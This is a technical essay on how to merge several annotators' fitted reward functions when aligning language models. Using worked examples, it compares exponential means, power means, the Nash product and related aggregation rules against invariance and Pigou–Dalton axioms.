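Fleurbaey and Zambrano offer a way to compare the two families, which is to ask how much one person may lose before society is worse off when another person, starting at the same level, gains without limit. With the exponential mean at α = −1, the answer is log 2, or about 0.69, wherever the two people start. With the power mean at p = −1, it is half the starting level, so someone who starts at 2 can fall to 1 and someone who starts at 10 can fall to 5. For incomes, Fleurbaey and Zambrano object that the exponential family lets a poor person fall to zero. But zero income is a definite condition, while the zero of a reward function is set by the fitting procedure, so "half of annotator 3's reward" has no meaning until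 someone has chosen a zero.

The Nash product shows how much depends on that choice. The running example contains a negative reward, so we have to add something to every reward before we can use the product at all:

| Added to every reward | Product for X | Product for Y | Product for Z | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 32 | 27 | Y |
| 10 | 1521 | 1440 | 1331 | X |

Adding a constant C to every reward doesn't change any comparison an annotator would make, but it can change which response the Nash product picks. It picks Y when C is between 1 and about 3.54, and X when C is larger. When C is large, log(C + r) is close to log C + r/C, which is linear in r, so the Nash product ranks responses almost exactly as the mean does. A developer who adds a large constant to be safe is therefore more or less using the mean.

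The plain mean is the only additive rule that depends on neither the common zero nor the common unit, because rescaling the rewards is equivalent to changing α unless α is 0. If we drop continuity, leximin also has this property, since adding a common constant or multiplying by a common positive factor never changes the order of any two rewards.

### Separate zeros leave only the plain mean

Each annotator's zero is arbitrary and independent of the others', so invariance to a common shift is not enough. Separate-zeros independence requires that adding a constant c_i to annotator i's reward in two reward vectors never change how the vectors are ranked, even when the constants differ between annotators.

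With α = −1, the exponential mean violates this condition. Add 5 to all of annotator 3's rewards and leave the others alone:

| Rewards | X | Y | Z | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | 0.06 | 0.86 | 1.00 | Z |
| Annotator 3's raised by 5 | 3.24 | 2.38 | 1.40 | X |

Every annotator's choice probabilities stay the same, but the winner switches from annotator 3's favourite response to the one annotator 3 likes least, because annotator 3 now looks like the best-off person under X. Much smaller shifts also change the winner. Raising annotator 3's rewards by more than about 0.31 makes Y win, and raising them by more than about 2.31 makes X win. In the second row, the plain mean of every response rises by 5/3, so ranking by the mean gives the same order.

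The additive form leaves only the mean, which can be shown with two annotators while everyone else's rewards stay fixed. By symmetry, (a + d, a) ties with (a, a + d). By translation independence, adding k to the second annotator's rewards preserves the tie, so (a + d, a + k) ties with (a, a + k + d). A gain of d from a is therefore worth as much as a gain of d from a + k. Since a, d and k were arbitrary, equal gains in reward have equal value everywhere, so g is a straight line.

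In fact, we don't even need the additive form. d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that strict monotonicity, symmetry and separate-zeros independence are enough once the ranking of two responses depends only on their own rewards. They adapted the argument from John Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty. It shows that any two vectors with the same total must tie. Take (3, 3, −1) and (2, 2, 1), which both add up to 5:

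1. Sort each vector from lowest to highest, which symmetry permits. This gives (−1, 3, 3) and (1, 2, 2).
2. In each position, subtract the smaller of the two entries from both vectors, which separate-zeros independence permits. Subtracting −1, 2 and 2 leaves (0, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0).
3. Sort again to get (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 2), then subtract 0, 0 and 1. This leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).
4. Sort once more. Both vectors are now (0, 0, 1), so they tie, and so must the vectors we started with.

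If one vector has a higher total, we can lower one of its entries until the totals agree. The lowered vector then ties with the other one, and by strict monotonicity the original ranks above both. The proof doesn't assume continuity, and it works for two annotators as well as for three. It also doesn't assume independence of unconcerned annotators, because separate-zeros independence implies it. If an annotator gives both responses the same reward, we can shift that reward to any other level without changing the ranking.

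The theorem shows a slip in Park and colleagues' axioms. They define translation independence using a shift c in R^N, a list of one number per annotator. Read literally, this is separate-zeros independence. All their exponential rules except the plain mean violate it, as the shift (0, 0, 5) in the table demonstrates, and their six axioms would then yield only the plain mean. They presumably intended c to be a single number added to every annotator's reward, in which case the family they state does follow. The revision they posted on 27 May 2024 still defines c as a vector.

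A related difficulty arises in *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses the exponential mean with a negative α to choose among candidate responses when raters disagree. The paper mentions as an advantage that adding a constant to the reward adds the same constant to the merged value, which is useful because learned reward models often have an arbitrary zero and unit. This solves the problem of the arbitrary zero when all the scores come from one reward model and share one unknown constant, but not when each rater has a separately fitted reward function with its own unknown constant. The arbitrary unit remains a problem in either case.

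### Is a better-off annotator just a different zero?

One could object that separate-zeros independence is too strong. Marchant, in *Utilitarianism without individual utilities*, complains that invariance conditions don't distinguish a change in people's well-being from a change in the numbers that represent it, a problem that Michael Morreau and John Weymark had analysed at length. Adding 5 to annotator 3's rewards could mean only that we have started measuring from a different point, in which case the ranking should not change. But it could also mean that annotator 3 is 5 units better off whatever the model replies, which may be a good reason to stop giving annotator 3 priority. Separate-zeros independence requires the same ranking in both cases.

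The objection is right about welfare in general, where there are many ways to tell that someone is badly off. It is weaker when comparisons are the only evidence, because the labels would be the same whether an annotator had a higher level or a different zero. But the theorem does not show that inequality is unimportant. d’Aspremont and Gevers remark that the sum's lack of concern for distribution comes directly from the invariance axiom. A developer who wants to favour worse-off annotators has to get the zeros from somewhere other than the comparisons.

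The corresponding condition for units requires the ranking of responses to stay the same when each annotator's rewards are multiplied by a separate positive factor. Zhong and colleagues point out that within the power family, only the Nash product satisfies it. Multiplying annotator 1's rewards by 100 multiplies every response's product by 100, so the order stays the same. The Nash product therefore suits a developer who knows each annotator's zero but not their unit. Comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model instead identify each annotator's unit but not their zero.

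If a rule must give the same result when each annotator's zero and unit are changed independently, no acceptable rule exists. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that such a rule, given independence of irrelevant alternatives, can use only each person's ranking, so by Arrow's theorem, one annotator must be a dictator. Knowing that all annotators share a zero doesn't help unless we also know where it is. If we add 1 to everyone's rewards and then multiply annotator i's by β_i, we get β_i r_i + β_i, where the shift β_i can differ between annotators.

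| Change that must make no difference | Symmetric, strictly monotonic, additive rules that remain |
|---|---|
| Same constant for all | Exponential means, including the plain mean |
| Same factor for all (positive rewards) | Power means, including the plain and geometric means |
| Same constant and same factor for all | Plain mean |
| Separate constants | Plain mean |
| Separate factors (positive rewards) | Geometric mean |
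| Separate constants and separate factors | None |

### Ways to fix the zero and the unit

Someone who wants a rule other than the mean has to make the annotators' rewards comparable before merging them. d’Aspremont and Gevers describe this in their survey as a preparation stage, and warn that other people won't necessarily agree with the result. (A constant added to the merged reward afterwards is harmless, because training with a KL penalty ignores it.)

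Zhong and colleagues write each party's reward as a weighted sum of a response's features plus a constant C_0 shared by all parties. To keep every reward positive, they require C_0 to exceed the weighted sum's largest possible absolute value. They state that C_0 cancels out of every comparison and that different values may lead to different policies. If the largest absolute value in the running example is 3, C_0 could be 3.1 or 4, for example. The Nash product is highest for Y when C_0 is 3.1 (78.1, 80.6 and 68.9 for X, Y and Z) and for X when C_0 is 4 (147, 144 and 125).

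A shared constant also doesn't guarantee a shared zero. Suppose we add a fixed vector v to the features of every response. All differences between responses stay the same, so the weights still fit the comparisons, but each party's rewards move by that party's weights times v. The parties have different weights, so their zeros move by different amounts. A constant is easy to declare and document, but the resulting zero has no meaning an annotator could recognise.

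The developer can instead score each response by how much more an annotator likes it than a fixed reference response to the same prompt. This uses only differences, which the developer can infer from the comparisons, and any constant specific to an annotator or a prompt cancels. A reward of 0 now means "as good as the reference". Zou and colleagues report that their main conclusions held when they replaced raters' absolute scores with comparisons against the base model's response.

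This method can be unaffected by separate shifts in the annotators' zeros and still permit rules other than the mean because it drops one of the theorem's assumptions, that the ranking of two responses depends only on the rewards for those two. Here the ranking also depends on the rewards for a third response. Bargaining theory similarly uses a reference alternative, which is the outcome if the parties don't agree. Zhong and colleagues mention a similar version of the Nash product, which multiplies the parties' gains over their individual zeros and considers only options from which everyone gains.

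The choice of reference can determine which response ranks first. In the running example with α = −1, whichever of the three responses serves as the reference comes first. Any move away from it lowers someone's reward by at least one unit, and the exponential mean weights losses below the reference heavily. The Nash version favours the reference even more strongly, since no response improves on another for all three annotators. Using the current model's reply as the reference therefore biases the result towards that reply. Using a reply that everyone finds poor avoids this problem. If the reference is a bare refusal with rewards (0, 0, −2), the exponential mean ranks Y first, while the product of gains is highest for X (the products are 9, 8 and 3).

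Estimation error is another difficulty. If the fitted reward function overrates the reference for annotator 3, all of annotator 3's other rewards on that prompt are too low by the same amount, and the merged ranking tilts towards annotator 3. Averaging over a large sample of the reference model's responses makes the zero less noisy and also weakens the advantage of any particular response.

In **per-prompt standardising**, the developer either subtracts each annotator's mean over the candidate responses and divides by the standard deviation, or rescales each annotator's rewards to run from 0 to 1. This fixes both the zero and the unit without any outside information. Marchant notes that adding up utilities scaled from 0 to 1 is called relative utilitarianism and has a body of axiomatic work behind it. But Marchant's own axioms, which are about preferences over lotteries, not utilities, allow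 a family of scalings, of which 0 to 1 is only one.

Standardising makes the ranking of two responses depend on which others are on the list, though this can be avoided by computing each annotator's mean and spread over a fixed sample of responses, chosen in advance. Standardising also removes information about how much each annotator cares. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 have rewards of 0.2 for X and 0 for Z, so they pick X only 55 times in 100, while annotator 3 has −1 for X and 1 for Z and picks Z 88 times in 100. The mean favours Z. If each annotator's rewards are stretched to run from 0 to 1, annotators 1 and 2 have 1 for X and 0 for Z, annotator 3 has the reverse, and the mean favours X. Two nearly indifferent people have then outvoted one with a clear preference, even if their 55% was a fluke of a small sample. But stretching does stop annotators from gaining influence just by choosing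 more consistently.

With α = −1, the methods lead to different responses from the same comparisons:

| Method | X | Y | Z | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X as reference | 0 | −0.66 | −1.60 | X |
| Y as reference, or subtracting each annotator's mean | −0.14 | 0 | −0.66 | Y |
| Z as reference | −0.94 | −0.14 | 0 | Z |
| Bare refusal as reference | 1.86 | 2.00 | 1.34 | Y |
| Stretching from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.24 | X |

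The plain mean picks X in every row. Of these options, a reference sample fixed in advance is the easiest to defend, because people can read what defines its zero and the comparisons determine everyone's distance from it. It does not set the unit, which still rests on the assumption that equally consistent choices reflect equally strong preferences. Marchant observes that this kind of assumption is hard to avoid, because a procedure that starts from preferences alone treats two people with the same preferences identically, even if one of them has more at stake.

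### Probability judgements

Park and colleagues also consider asking annotators for more than a choice. Each annotator i spreads probability over a list of responses, giving response y a share P_i(y). The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists, connects the shares with rewards:

P_i(y) = exp(r_i(y)) / (sum of exp(r_i(y′)) over all responses y′ on the list)

A rule for opinion pooling then merges the shares directly. The pooled share of y is proportional to

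((P_1(y)^α + ... + P_N(y)^α) / N)^(1/α)

At α = 1 this averages the probabilities, and in the limit at α = 0 it takes their geometric mean. The method needs fewer labels, because a single stated split of 73% to 27% gives a reward gap that would otherwise take many repeated choices to estimate. It doesn't reveal the zero, because adding a constant to all of an annotator's rewards multiplies the numerator and denominator of the formula by the same number and leaves the shares unchanged.

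Theorem 4.3 in Park and colleagues nevertheless states that opinion pooling of the shares with a given α produces the same distribution as merging the rewards by the exponential mean with that α and then applying the Plackett–Luce formula. Annotator i's share is P_i(y) = exp(r_i(y) + C_i), where C_i is minus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. The pooled share is then proportional to the exponential of the exponential mean of r_i(y) + C_i. If every C_i equals the same C, it factors out and the theorem follows. If the constants differ, they act as separate shifts, and the exponential mean is sensitive to those unless α is 0.

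The proof sets all the constants equal, but the theorem's assumptions don't justify this. The theorem assumes that the annotators' rewards have a common lower bound, and the proof appeals to a common upper bound. Even with both bounds, the constants can differ. Rewards of (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) both range from 0 to 1, but their constants are −1.55 and −1.86.

In the running example the constants are −3.41 for annotators 1 and 2 and −1.41 for annotator 3, and the two procedures disagree at α = −1:

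| Procedure | Share of X | Share of Y | Share of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the annotators' shares | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Merge the rewards, then convert to shares | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

One can repair the theorem by requiring the sum of exp(r_i(y)) over the list to be the same for every annotator. This is a convention for choosing the zero, and opinion pooling follows it automatically because it uses log P_i(y) in place of r_i(y).

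This convention has the same weakness as standardising, because the total depends on which responses are listed. If we add a fourth response W, to which annotators 1 and 2 give −5 and annotator 3 gives 5, most of annotator 3's probability moves to W. Annotator 3's shares of X, Y and Z become very small, and a negative α gives small shares extra weight. The pooled shares of X, Y, Z and W become 0.11, 0.29, 0.59 and 0.005, so adding W changes the winner from Y to Z even though W comes last. A language model can produce far more responses than anyone could list, so whoever chooses the short list for the annotators also sets their zeros.

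## Pigou–Dalton transfers and the degree of inequality aversion

Suppose a developer has given the annotators a shared zero and unit, for example by scoring every response against a fixed reference sample. The four basic axioms and translation independence then leave only the exponential means, one for each value of α. Different values of α can give very different rankings. In the running example, α = 0 puts X first and α = −1 puts Z first. The remaining axiom on Park and colleagues' list, the Pigou–Dalton principle, settles the sign of α. The developer must still choose its size by deciding how much better-off annotators should give up for worse-off ones.

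### The transfer condition

Sattinger (2019) traces the Pigou–Dalton principle to the economists A. C. Pigou (1912) and Hugh Dalton (1920). It originally held that moving a little money from a richer person to a poorer one should make society better off. For annotators, a Pigou–Dalton transfer takes some reward from one annotator and gives the same amount to another who had less, leaving a smaller gap between them and everyone else's reward unchanged. If r_i > r_j, the new rewards are r_i − t and r_j + t, where 0 < t < r_i − r_j.

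The Pigou–Dalton condition compares two responses, and no annotator actually transfers reward to another. Suppose response X has rewards (3, 3, −1) and a slightly reworded version has rewards (3, 2, 0). The rewording amounts to a transfer of one unit from annotator 2 to annotator 3. The strict form of the axiom requires the new version to rank above X, and the weak form requires it to rank at least as high.

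Some economists also require that the two people not change places. Fleurbaey and Zambrano note that the looser version, which allows a swap as long as the gap shrinks, is called the Muirhead–Dalton principle. The two versions are equivalent for a symmetric rule. For example, moving three units from annotator 2 to annotator 3 turns (3, 3, −1) into (3, 0, 2), which ties with (3, 2, 0), and moving only one unit gives (3, 2, 0) without a swap.

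The axiom doesn't rank X, Y and Z. Going from X to Y takes two units in total from annotators 1 and 2 and gives only one to annotator 3, so it isn't a transfer. Combined with symmetry and strict monotonicity, the strict form does rank some pairs with different totals. Add up the lowest reward, the two lowest, and so on. If none of these sums is smaller for one response than for another, and at least one is larger, the first response must rank higher. But here the sums cross:

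| Response | Lowest | Two lowest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

### Transfers and the shape of g

An additive rule ranks by the sum of g(r_i). A transfer changes only two terms of that sum, so the rest cancel. Take two annotators with rewards a and b, where a < b, and transfer half the gap, so that both end up at (a + b)/2. The strict form requires

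2g((a + b)/2) > g(a) + g(b)

for every such pair. In other words, the graph of g at the midpoint must lie above the straight line joining its values at a and b. For a continuous function, this is the same as strict concavity: the slope of g falls all the way along.

Strict concavity is also sufficient. A transfer of t raises the worse-off annotator's term by g(a + t) − g(a) and lowers the other's by g(b) − g(b − t). Both intervals have length t, but the first starts lower, where g is steeper, so the gain is larger than the loss. The weak form needs only ordinary concavity, which allows g to have linear segments.

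In the exponential family, g is −exp(αr) when α is negative, which is strictly concave. It is a straight line at α = 0, and exp(αr), which curves the other way, when α is positive. The merged rewards for the reworded response show the difference:

| α | (3, 3, −1) | (3, 2, 0) | Weak form | Strict form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 | Fails | Fails |
| 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 | Holds | Fails |
| −1 | 0.06 | 0.93 | Holds | Holds |

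### Correcting the uniqueness claim

The six axioms select the exponential means with finite α < 0, or with finite α ≤ 0 if only the weak transfer condition is required. Park and colleagues instead state that their whole family, with α anywhere from −∞ to ∞, is the only one that satisfies all six. They are right that no rule outside the family does, provided there are at least three annotators and translation independence refers to a common shift. However, positive values of α violate even the weak transfer condition, and α = 0 violates the strict one. At α = −∞ and α = ∞, the rule ranks by the lowest or the highest reward alone, which breaks strict monotonicity. Of the values at which Park and colleagues trained models (−∞, −1, 0, 1 and ∞), only −1 meets all six axioms in their strict forms.

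Their transfer condition, as printed, also mistakenly keeps the gap between the two annotators fixed instead of their total. If the gap is fixed, both annotators gain or lose the same amount, except that they may also swap places. Monotonicity and symmetry already decide such cases, so the printed condition has nothing to do with inequality. Park and colleagues did not correct the error in their May 2024 revision.

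This slip matters more because the translation axiom mistakenly allows a separate shift for each annotator. Only the plain mean satisfies the axiom in that form, and no transfer changes the plain mean. If one corrects the transfer condition to its strict form but leaves the translation axiom as printed, no rule satisfies all the axioms.

None of this affects the models they trained. A developer might have a reason to use a positive α, such as wanting responses that at least one person loves, but the six axioms do not provide such a reason.

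### Kolm, Pollak and Atkinson

Economists knew both families half a century ago. *Inequality and welfare* credits the translation-independent one to Robert Pollak (1971) and Serge-Christophe Kolm (1976), and the scale-independent one, the power means, to Anthony Atkinson (1970). Atkinson and Kolm wanted to measure income inequality. The Kolm–Pollak measure is the plain mean minus the exponential mean, which is how much average reward one could give up in exchange for perfect equality. At α = −0.3 this is 0.58 for X, 0.14 for Y and 0 for Z. Atkinson's index expresses this kind of sacrifice as a share of the mean.

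When α is close to 0, the Kolm–Pollak measure is approximately |α|/2 times the variance of the rewards, so the exponential mean behaves much like the mean minus a variance penalty. Unlike that rule, the exponential mean never ranks a response lower because an annotator likes it more.

Atkinson's family has an inequality parameter η, with p = 1 − η, and satisfies the strict transfer condition whenever η is above 0. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, state that a small gain for someone with utility u counts (v/u)^η times as much as the same gain for someone with a higher utility v. This ratio depends on where the reward scale has its zero. At η = 1, a small gain in annotator 3's reward under X counts five times as much as the same gain in annotator 1's if the developer adds 2 to all the rewards, and 1.4 times as much if the developer adds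 10.

### What a value of α means

For the exponential mean, the rate of exchange between two annotators depends on the difference between their rewards. If annotator i's reward rises slightly, the merged reward rises by that amount times exp(αr_i) divided by the sum of exp(αr_j) over all annotators. At α = −0.3, a small increase for an annotator at −1 therefore raises the merged reward exp(0.3 × 4) ≈ 3.3 times as much as the same increase for an annotator at 3. The table gives this ratio for annotators 3 and 1 under X, followed by the merged rewards.

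| α | Ratio under X | X | Y | Z | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 | X |
| −0.1 | 1.5 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.00 | X |
| −0.2 | 2.2 | 1.29 | 1.24 | 1.00 | X |
| −0.3 | 3.3 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.00 | Y |
| −0.5 | 7.4 | 0.72 | 1.09 | 1.00 | Y |
| −1 | 54.6 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 1.00 | Z |

Going from X to Y raises annotator 3 from −1 to 0 and lowers each of the other two from 3 to 2. These intervals are three units apart, so annotator 3's gain counts exp(3|α|) times as much as each loss. The gain outweighs both losses together when exp(3|α|) exceeds 2, which happens when α is below the switching point of −0.23. From Y to Z, the intervals are only one unit apart, so the switching point is α = −0.69.

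In the row for α = −0.2, annotator 3 counts more than twice as much as each of the others under X, yet X still ranks above Y because that ratio applies only to very small changes. A small first step from X towards Y is an improvement, but the gap closes along the way, and moving all the way to Y is worse than staying at X. Fleurbaey and Zambrano warn about the same confusion in surveys, where researchers ask people about large transfers and then interpret the answers with a formula that holds only for tiny ones.

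If responses were available at every point between X and Z, the best one would leave a gap of log 2/|α| between annotator 3 and the others, because at that gap annotator 3 counts twice as much as each of them. A developer could therefore choose α by deciding how far behind one annotator must be before one unit for that person is worth two units taken from others, then dividing log 2 by that gap to get |α|. If the gap is two units, α is −0.35 and Y comes first.

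Another way to choose α is to ask, as Fleurbaey and Zambrano do, how much one person may lose while another gains without limit. In the exponential family, the maximum loss is (log 2)/|α|, or (log 3)/|α| if two others gain. (They write the parameter with the opposite sign.) A developer who has three annotators and would allow one to lose at most two units should use α = −(log 3)/2, or about −0.55, and again gets Y.

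Chen and Hooker complained in 2020 that parameters of this kind have no apparent meaning outside the formula, so nobody knows what value to pick. They prefer a rule with a threshold Δ, measured in units of utility, that gives priority to people within Δ of the worst-off person. The sacrifice question largely resolves the complaint, since log 2/|α| is in units of reward too, but few people have intuitions about units of reward. One could describe these units through choices. For example, a loss of two units is the difference in reward between two responses when an annotator picks the better one 88 times in 100.

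Surveys about income offer some guidance on how averse to inequality people are. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite average values of η of 2.9 among students and 3.27 in a representative sample from Ontario. At η = 3, it is worth giving someone a dollar even if this takes eight dollars from a person twice as rich. Fleurbaey and Zambrano suspect that questions about sacrifice would produce even higher values, because the loss to one person stands out. These numbers can't be converted into a value of α, because "twice as rich" has no counterpart for rewards without a meaningful zero. But they suggest that the plain mean is further from public opinion on income than a moderately averse rule would be.

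### Very negative α

As α falls, the exponential mean approaches the lowest reward, and there is a simple limit on how far away it can be. Let m be the lowest of N rewards and let α be negative. Each term exp(αr_i) is at most exp(αm), and at least one equals it. The average of the terms therefore lies between exp(αm)/N and exp(αm). Taking logarithms and dividing by α, which reverses the order, gives

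m ≤ exponential mean ≤ m + (log N)/|α|

With three annotators and α = −5, the merged reward is within 0.22 of the minimum. X, Y and Z get −0.78, 0.22 and 1.00, compared with minimums of −1, 0 and 1. For a fixed α, this bound grows slowly with the number of annotators. Keeping it at 0.22 with 1,000 annotators requires α of about −31.

Park and colleagues mention leximin in connection with the limit α → −∞, but the merged reward converges to the lowest individual reward, which is what maximin compares. For example, (3, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 1) have the same lowest reward. Leximin ranks the first higher, and so does the exponential mean for every finite α, because it is monotonic. But the difference in merged reward shrinks to 0.11 at α = −10 and 0.01 at α = −100. Such small differences give a language model little training signal in favor of the first response.

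The connection with leximin concerns rankings. If two reward vectors aren't reorderings of each other, the lowest entry left after cancelling the entries they share belongs to only one of them. Once |α| is large enough, that entry's term outweighs all the remaining terms of the other vector, so the vector containing it ranks lower, as it does under leximin. The required |α| depends on how far that entry lies below the other vector's lowest remaining entry. This distance can be arbitrarily small, so no single α reproduces leximin for every pair.

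### Do rewards measure anything worth equalising?

The transfer condition makes sense only if the annotators' rewards have a common zero, so that one can tell who is better off, and a common unit, so that one can tell whether the total has stayed the same. Adding 5 to all of annotator 3's rewards changes none of that annotator's choices, but the rewording that turned (3, 3, −1) into (3, 2, 0) now turns (3, 3, 4) into (3, 2, 5). That is a transfer from a worse-off annotator to a better-off one, so the strict axiom ranks the reworded version lower instead of higher.

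Such errors matter more when |α| is larger. If a misplaced zero makes all of an annotator's rewards d units too low, that annotator's influence relative to everyone else's is too large by a factor of exp(|α|d). For an error of one unit, the factor is 1.35 at α = −0.3 and 2.7 at α = −1. For five units, it is 4.5 and 148. Uncertainty about the zeros is therefore a good reason to stay close to the plain mean, even for someone who cares a lot about inequality.

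The developer also needs more data from each annotator. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the rest. Both have the same mean, but any rule that satisfies the strict transfer condition ranks the first higher. Halpern and colleagues report results by two research groups showing that one comparison per annotator is not enough to determine which of two responses a more egalitarian objective should favour. A population in which everyone is indifferent produces the same 50–50 split as one divided into two strongly opposed halves. Two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the distribution of preferences, under mild conditions on its structure. Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses or recording how long they take to choose can also help.

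Even accurate rewards might be the wrong thing to equalise. Heitzig and Potham, in their work on AI systems that empower people, distribute each person's power to achieve goals, measured in bits, where one bit corresponds to a free choice between two outcomes. Someone with almost no choices should clearly have priority, but a low reward may only mean that an annotator found one reply to one prompt slightly too chatty.

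Aversion to inequality within single responses can make every annotator worse off across many responses. Suppose there are two annotators and two prompts. Each prompt has a bland reply with rewards (0, 0) and a reply that one annotator strongly prefers, with rewards (3, −1) on the first prompt and (−1, 3) on the second. At α = −1 the merged reward of (3, −1) is −0.33, below the bland reply's 0, so a developer who merges separately for each prompt trains towards the bland reply both times. Each annotator then averages 0, whereas each would average 1 if they took turns getting the reply they prefer. At α = −0.3 the merged rewards favour taking turns.

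Low rewards do not average out across prompts when the same annotator always receives them. For example, if annotator 3 belongs to a religious minority and the model gives a reply like X on every prompt about death or marriage, annotator 3 receives −1 each time. Whether a negative α protects anyone depends on whether the low rewards keep going to the same people. A developer can check this from the individual reward functions before choosing α.

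Utilitarians would reply that the plain mean already accounts for serious harm. If X seriously distressed annotator 3, that annotator's reward for X would be below −1, and if it were below −2, the plain mean would rank Y above X. Utilitarians favour giving money to the poor because a dollar does more good there, and they would say that applying a concave g to utility itself counts the same consideration twice. Harsanyi's theorem supports their view formally, and *The Sign Estimator* uses it to justify adding up rewards. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2012), in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, find that uncertainty also narrows the alternatives. Among the rules they study, only the utilitarian rule and a special multiplicative form satisfy a condition much like independence of unconcerned annotators.

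The double-counting reply is strong if rewards measure how much is at stake for each person, but Bradley–Terry rewards measure how consistently people choose. An annotator who finds X very hurtful can still reject it only 73 times in 100 because of haste, and the plain mean will then underrate the harm. A negative α corrects for this only if the people whose harms the rewards understate also tend to have the lowest rewards.

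### Can one annotator block everyone else?

For any negative α, g has an upper limit, so some losses are too large for any gains to others to outweigh. Suppose all annotators start at the same level and a share s of them lose the same amount. The merged reward falls if that amount exceeds log(1/s)/|α|, however much the others gain. Setting s = 1/2 and s = 1/3 gives Fleurbaey and Zambrano's two results. The table shows the largest loss that gains to others can outweigh.

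| Who loses | α = −0.1 | α = −0.3 | α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator in 3 | 11.0 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| One in 10 | 23.0 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| One in 1,000 | 69.1 | 23.0 | 6.9 |

At α = −1, a single annotator among 1,000 therefore has something close to a veto: they can block a response that the other 999 love if it lowers their own reward by more than 6.9 units. An annotator with a gap of 6.9 would pick the disliked response about once in 1,000 comparisons, and no annotator labels enough pairs to establish a rate that low. If an annotator rejects a certain kind of response every time, the fitting procedure keeps widening the gap until it is limited by the penalty the developer uses to keep the reward function's weights small. The veto would then depend on a training setting, and it would also tempt annotators to exaggerate their dislikes.

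At α = −0.3, the corresponding loss is 23 units, and the veto practically disappears. A group of a tenth of the annotators still gets meaningful protection, since no gains to others can justify its members each losing more than 7.7 units. The objection is therefore a good one against a very negative α, but much weaker against inequality aversion in general.

Heitzig and Potham intend a veto, and choose their degree of aversion so that giving another person more power cannot make up for reducing one person's power from one bit to zero, which takes away the last choice between two options. They use g(w) = −2^(−ξw) with ξ = 1, which is the exponential rule with α = −log 2. The guarantee covers gains to one other person who already has at least one bit. If three people have one bit each, and one loses it while the other two rise to three bits, the sum of g increases from −1.5 to −1.25. Protecting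 one person against gains to everyone else in a population of N would require ξ to be at least log₂ N, or about 10 for 1,000 people.

### Do people accept the principle?

Economists usually treat the transfer principle as obvious, but many other people don't. Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, asked students numerical and verbal questions about which income distributions were more unequal. The answers suggested that neither the transfer principle nor decomposability, a close relative of independence of unconcerned annotators, had universal support. Amiel and Cowell (1999) is a book based on a large international questionnaire of students. Amiel, Cowell and Slottje (2004), in *Why Do People Violate the Transfer Principle?*, questioned economics students at 17 American universities and examined whether personal characteristics such as family income, sex and number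 of siblings could explain the violations.

Approval was particularly low for some transfers that did not involve the richest or poorest person. *Does the Gini index represent* (2024) offers the plausible explanation that narrowing one gap does not necessarily reduce overall inequality. In its example, the second-richest person pays for a transfer while the richest pays nothing. The rewording of X has a similar effect. Annotators 1 and 2 both start at 3, but only annotator 2 gives anything up, which creates a gap between them.

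These studies asked students about income, and the 1992 questions were about inequality. Someone can deny that a transfer makes a distribution more equal and still think the result is better. So the studies don't refute the axiom as a condition on merged rewards, though they undermine any claim that everyone would obviously accept it.

Chen and Hooker worry instead that reducing inequality gives no particular priority to the people who need it most. An inequality measure may treat a rearrangement among millionaires as equivalent to one that helps the very poor. The exponential mean with a negative α avoids this, which brings it closer to the students' answers than the axiom alone. At α = −1, changing (3, 3, −1) to (3, 2, 0) raises the merged reward by 0.87. A transfer of the same size between the two better-off annotators, from (5, 3, −1) to (4, 4, −1), raises it by only 0.007.

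## Checking the candidate rules against the axioms

The exponential mean with a negative α satisfies all six axioms Park and colleagues list, but its ranking can change when the developer rescales the rewards or shifts one annotator's zero point. Other rules have different weaknesses. The table compares eleven rules for three or more annotators. For monotonicity and Pigou–Dalton, it shows the strongest form each rule satisfies.

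| Rule | Rewards allowed | Monotonicity | Symmetry | Continuity | Independence of unconcerned | Translation | Scale | Separate zeros | Pigou–Dalton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Any | Strict | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Exponential mean, α < 0 | Any | Strict | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Strict |
| Exponential mean, α > 0 | Any | Strict | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
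| Maximin | Any | Weak | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Weak |
| Leximin | Any | Strict | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Strict |
| Maximum | Any | Weak | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Median | Any | Weak | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nash product | Positive | Strict | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Strict |
| Other power means | Positive | Strict | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Strict if p < 1, no if p > 1 |
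| Ordered weighted average, falling weights | Any | Strict | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Strict |
| Mean of standardised rewards | Any, if each annotator's rewards vary | Strict | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last row, the list of responses is held fixed. The ordered weighted average has positive weights that strictly decrease from the lowest reward to the highest.

### Sums of a function of each reward

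The plain mean, the exponential means, the Nash product and the other power means all rank by a sum of g(r_i), so they satisfy the first four axioms. The strict form of Pigou–Dalton also requires the slope of g to fall as rewards grow. The slope falls for the Nash product and for power means with p below 1, but rises for p above 1. At p = 2, for example, moving rewards from (1, 3) to (2, 2) lowers the sum of squares from 10 to 8. Park and colleagues state that power means of every degree satisfy their axioms once scale independence replaces translation independence, but this is wrong for p > 1.

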